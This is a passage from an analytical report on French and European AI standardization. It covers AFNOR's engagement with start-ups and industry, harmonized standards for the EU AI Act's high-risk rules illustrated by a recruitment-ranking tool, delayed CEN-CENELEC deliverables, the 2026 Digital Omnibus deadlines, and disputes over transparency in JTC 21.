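In December 2021, while AFNOR was still preparing the roadmap, AFNOR and the SGPI formed a partnership with France Digitale, an association of more than 1,800 start-ups and investors. ActuIA quotes Chiaroni as calling it "fundamental to strengthen the maturity of the startup ecosystem" on AI regulation and standards. The partnership gave France Digitale a place on AFNOR's AI committee and, through it, access to European and international standards work, which included very few start-ups. Maya Noël, the association's managing director, expected the new rules and standards to make some AI projects more expensive and warned about the burden on the smallest companies.

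The platform run by AFNOR and Hub France IA was a larger effort, with nine online sessions between October 2022 and April 2023. The sessions drew 251 attendances, though the number of participants was probably lower because people could come more than once. The launch meeting had 46 attendees and the smallest workshop had 10. Subjects included risk, ethics, environmental impact and how compliance relates to innovation.

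Hub France IA's report rates users' knowledge of regulation as insufficient and their knowledge of standards as nil (*nulle*). It doesn't treat users' ignorance of standards as a failure, because they are at the end of the supply chain and don't need to learn how standards govern design. That reasoning is fair for someone who sorts applications with a purchased program, but less convincing for the department that buys the program, which ought to know which standards to ask the supplier about.

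Providers knew more, especially about bias, because biased data also makes their models perform worse. They worried most about cost, because they expected to need standards to show compliance and thought small firms would struggle to pay for the documents and apply them. Companies with few staff found it hard even to find the relevant standards. In response, the report recommended a full risk catalogue, trust criteria that small firms could apply, and a guide matching each characteristic to the relevant standards.

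These findings come from discussions with people who chose to attend, so they give a rough picture of French firms at best. The report gives attendance figures but not the number of participants who later joined a committee, although the project's final aim was to get people to help write standards. The workshops also could not make the standards documents cheaper. Sales of these documents partly finance the French standards system, which limits how far AFNOR can simplify access on its own.

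### The objection from the metal industries

Some of the companies that AI standards were meant to help doubted the whole approach. Franck Gambelli, health and safety director at UIMM, the French federation of metalworking industries, set out these doubts in 2022 in *Que peut-on attendre de la normalisation en matière d'intelligence artificielle ?* He advised standards bodies not to make a business of AI by artificially stimulating the market for certification and training.

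Gambelli also thought that digital specialists were ignoring the factories where AI would be used. A factory owner who installs a robot is the first to face civil and criminal liability if it injures a worker. Europe already had laws on workplace safety and on machinery, with harmonized standards for machines. Gambelli wanted AI specialists to write standards for the core of AI systems, and machine engineers and safety experts to lead on industrial applications. He also argued for technological neutrality, because a press has to keep the operator's hands safe whether gears, ordinary software or a neural network control it.

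Gambelli went too far when he claimed that the draft AI Act had no principle of risk analysis, because the draft required a risk management system for high-risk AI. Neutrality also has limits, because even if the safety goal can be the same for every press, the opacity that worried Chiaroni means a neural network needs different evidence of safety than a gear does. Gambelli's point about who writes the standards is stronger, since a general AI committee is unlikely to know how people work around a press.

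Neither Chiaroni nor AFNOR appears to have answered him publicly. Bezombes's slides from October 2022 address part of the problem but don't mention UIMM. He proposed common AI standards for terms, risk management and technical requirements, to which each sector would add its own risks and assessment schemes. He named keeping the two levels consistent as a challenge. SC 42 has since been working on a series about functional safety and AI, which Gambelli had asked standards writers to address.

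His warning about certification still applies. In April 2025, AFNOR staff presented ISO/IEC 42001 certification to companies as a way to stand out from competitors and gain credibility. Certification may well improve how a company manages AI. But JTC 21 had reported eight months earlier that the Commission would not harmonize the standard, so a company that bought certification mainly to prepare for the AI Act could easily have overestimated how much it would help.

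### AI in the 2025–2030 strategy

France's current plans are in the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*, which a national committee on standards policy drew up with its members. Only a few paragraphs cover AI. France intends to take an active part in SC 42 and JTC 21 and to bring European ethical principles into international standards. It wants requirements on transparency, risk management and fundamental rights that make compliance easier for companies and make French AI more competitive. It also plans to take the lead on sustainability, continuing the work on environmental impact that Fropier edited.

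Unlike the 2022 roadmap, the AI passage does not say what individual standards should contain. The strategy's more concrete commitments apply to all subjects. By 2030, France wants to be able to produce a strategic standard in less than twelve months, and CEN and CENELEC have allowed it to test a fast procedure. The strategy promises small firms simpler and fairer access, and says the business model of selling standards will inevitably change. It warns that a large share of France's active standards experts are close to retirement, and asks companies to make committee work part of a normal career.

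## Have harmonized standards made the AI Act's high-risk requirements workable?

Harmonized standards have not yet made most of the high-risk requirements workable. By late 2026 the EU's Official Journal had cited only one harmonized standard for the AI Act, on quality management, and JTC 21 was still working on the rest. The finished standard helps a company organize its work, but it does not specify how accurate a recruitment program has to be or how to test whether the program treats applicants fairly. Partly because so many standards were missing, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, and the makers of such a program now have until December 2027 to comply.

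### What the standards have to add

The table matches the ten subjects of the Commission's standardization request to articles of the Act and shows what each means for a company that sells software that ranks job applicants.

| Subject of the request | Article | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Look for risks to applicants throughout the tool's life and reduce them |
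| Datasets | 10 | Train and test on relevant, sufficiently representative data |
| Record keeping | 12 | Build in automatic logs |
| Transparency | 13 | Give employers instructions that let them interpret a ranking |
| Human oversight | 14 | Let a recruiter understand, overrule and stop the tool |
| Accuracy | 15 | Reach an appropriate level and declare it |
| Robustness | 15 | Make the tool cope with errors, such as a badly scanned CV |
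| Cybersecurity | 15 | Protect it from manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV |
| Quality management | 17 | Run a documented system for complying with the Act, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Show that the tool meets the requirements |

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the company must state that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. Before the engineers can measure accuracy, they need to decide what counts as a correct ranking, which the Act doesn't specify. If they compare the tool with the decisions of past recruiters, a tool that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score well. If they use later job performance, they have data only on the people who were hired. They could also pay a panel to judge old applications with the names removed, but this costs more.

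Suppose they use the panel, and it judges 400 past applicants to be qualified, 280 men and 120 women. The tool shortlists 290 of them (72.5 per cent), but the rate is 80 per cent for men (224) and only 55 per cent for women (66). Because the overall rate may look acceptable, a standard would need to require results for each group to reveal the gap. It would also need to require enough cases. With 120 women, the 95 per cent margin of error around the 55 per cent is about nine points either way. With 20 women it is about 22 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 33 to 77 per cent. Somebody would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

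Article 10 raises similar questions about data. The data must be sufficiently representative, but a standard has to specify which population it should represent. If few women applied to a firm in the past, a dataset can represent its applicants perfectly and still contain very few successful women. Checking for bias may also require information on ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law normally restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends this permission to organizations that use the systems, so an employer could run its own bias test.

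A vague standard would not help much with any of this. The European Commission described the checklist it will use to review finished standards in its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. A standard's text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification. A clause that only told providers to use "suitable" accuracy metrics would fail, since it would add almost nothing to the Act.

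About a dozen officials tried this checklist on all the drafts in February 2025. The main problems they found included the level of detail in the technical requirements and how the standards fitted together. Getting the detail right is hard because the same standards have to cover recruitment software, exam scoring and credit decisions. The more precisely the committee describes a test, the fewer of these systems it will suit, so Bisconti and Galisai want to leave the thresholds to sector profiles.

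### Who checks the tool

Some high-risk AI systems don't need a notified body. The maker of the recruitment tool, for example, carries out the whole assessment itself.

Under Annex VI of the Act, the company checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that its design process and monitoring after sale match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which can be digital. It keeps the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it. No outside body has to examine the tool before an employer starts using it.

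The same applies to the other uses in Annex III, such as education and credit, except biometrics. The maker of a biometric system can avoid a notified body only by applying harmonized standards in full, so missing standards affect who checks the system as well as how. If the high-risk rules had applied in August 2026 as planned, every maker of a biometric system would have needed a notified body. But according to the 2026 regulation, member states were also late in setting up their frameworks for conformity assessment.

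If a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a surgical robot, already has to be examined by a notified body, that body also examines the product's AI. The 2026 regulation narrows this group somewhat. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software that just makes a machine more efficient does not count. The Commission may also limit the AI Act's requirements for a product if the legislation on that product gives the same protection.

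Cars and aircraft are in Section B, so their own safety laws mostly govern them. The Act requires the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it makes rules under those laws, but JTC 21's standards will not directly determine whether the driverless shuttle may carry passengers. Chiaroni's argument for standards seems to fit the system well, but the products he was most concerned with in 2021 are largely outside it.

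The result for the recruitment tool also falls short of the official labels and independent audits that he and Pons recommended in 2022. An employer could easily mistake the CE marking for a public certificate, but here the company selling the tool awards it to itself. An authority can still investigate once the tool is on sale, but it will probably do so only if someone suspects a problem, and rejected applicants rarely know how a program ranked them.

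### Three years of missed dates

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a version based on the final Act and extended the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

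In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The boards also introduced the shortcut that lets a standard skip its formal vote. They aimed to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

This speeds up the work but gives people outside the group less influence. The working groups normally write the text, but for these six drafts they receive it "for information and final comments". An expert from a small firm who thinks the accuracy clause ignores differences between men and women can object only after others have made the main choices. CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. But a comment has less value when the committee can publish without acting on it.

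EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to be finished. It failed its enquiry in January 2026, so it could not use the shortcut and still needed a formal vote. That vote closed on 11 June, according to a catalogue entry for the standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC approved the standard on 12 July, but approval alone gave it no special legal force. The Commission then reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026.

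It is unclear how much the presumption of conformity adds in this case. In its 2025 request, the European Commission describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The European Parliament's research service describes it more broadly, as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations". Under either reading, the standard gives the recruitment company a recognized way to organize its compliance, but it does not create a presumption that the company's rankings are accurate or its data representative.

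The other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The draft on risk management had gone to public enquiry in May, while those on logging, transparency and human oversight were unfinished in the summer. With ten weeks left in the year, the fourth-quarter target looked difficult for several of them.

### The new deadlines

By then the EU had changed the law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for AI in products under Section A of Annex I as 2 August 2028, a year later than the original date.

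The missing standards were one stated reason for this. According to the regulation's second recital, delays in preparing the standards and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment made the burden heavier than legislators had expected. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, but the final regulation sets fixed dates. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

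Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel had warned about the timetable in *European AI Standards* (March 2025), which draws on 23 interviews. They estimated that companies would need at least twelve months to implement the standards but would have about six before the original deadline. Their estimate offers a rough way to judge whether the new dates allow enough time. Twenty-three interviews can't give a precise figure for every company, and a large medical device maker with a compliance department will need less time than a ten-person firm that has never worked with a standard.

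EN 18286 passes this test, but the other standards may not. A provider of recruitment software has more than thirteen months between the citation of EN 18286 in October 2026 and the deadline in December 2027. If CEN and CENELEC published all the remaining standards at the end of 2026, and the Commission again took three months to cite them, providers would have about eight months with the legal benefit of the standards. Even if they started work from the published texts, they would have only eleven months. The risk management standard could come later still. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace the risk management standard would be cited in the spring of 2027, though a draft that passes its enquiry at the first attempt should move faster.

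Under the grace period in Article 111 of the Act, the high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system put on the market before the deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027 could avoid the requirements for as long as it makes no significant design changes. This spares firms from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

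If the standards fail, Article 41 of the Act allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said that it was not planning any but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to produce and could answer some of the questions about accuracy, but a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

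### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

A committee that decides how to measure discrimination in recruitment has some of a legislator's influence, but outsiders know little about who its members work for. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society (Euronews, 2025). Microsoft and IBM had four members each.

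The Commission disputes this. It cites a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may be partly compatible because a self-employed consultant could count as business in the first and as independent in the second. The questionnaire also covers only the experts who answered it. The Commission says that it holds no official statistics and that the membership list does not name the experts' employers, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

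Numbers are also an imperfect guide to influence. Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Yet Kilian, Jäck and Ebel found that influence in the committees was unequal. A multinational can send someone to every meeting for years, while the French workshops found that small firms had trouble even identifying the relevant standards. The EU does fund some groups that can counterbalance large companies. It gives the consumer organization ANEC an average of 1.37 million euros a year and the European Trade Union Confederation 366,000, but these sums cover all their standards work, not just AI.

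Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonized standards as part of EU law and said the Commission must monitor their preparation in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to the harmonized standards at issue.

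The Commission's emphasis shifted during the dispute. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies wrote or how they wrote it. A year later it accepted that it must monitor the process closely and check the final texts, and reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. It still refused to release the drafts, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafts and minutes earlier would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that any stakeholder can comment during the public enquiry.

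The legal distinction between a draft and a cited standard is reasonable, but it is less useful to someone who wants to influence the result, because the committee has usually chosen its metrics by the time of the enquiry. The law on this point is also unsettled. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president in April, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

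The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished texts was meaningful. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage those bodies to be more open, and announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

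Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organizations with their own confidentiality rules. Changing those rules without their agreement would probably take legislation. There will soon be an opportunity for that, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardization, which sets the standards bodies' current transparency duties (Adach 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).
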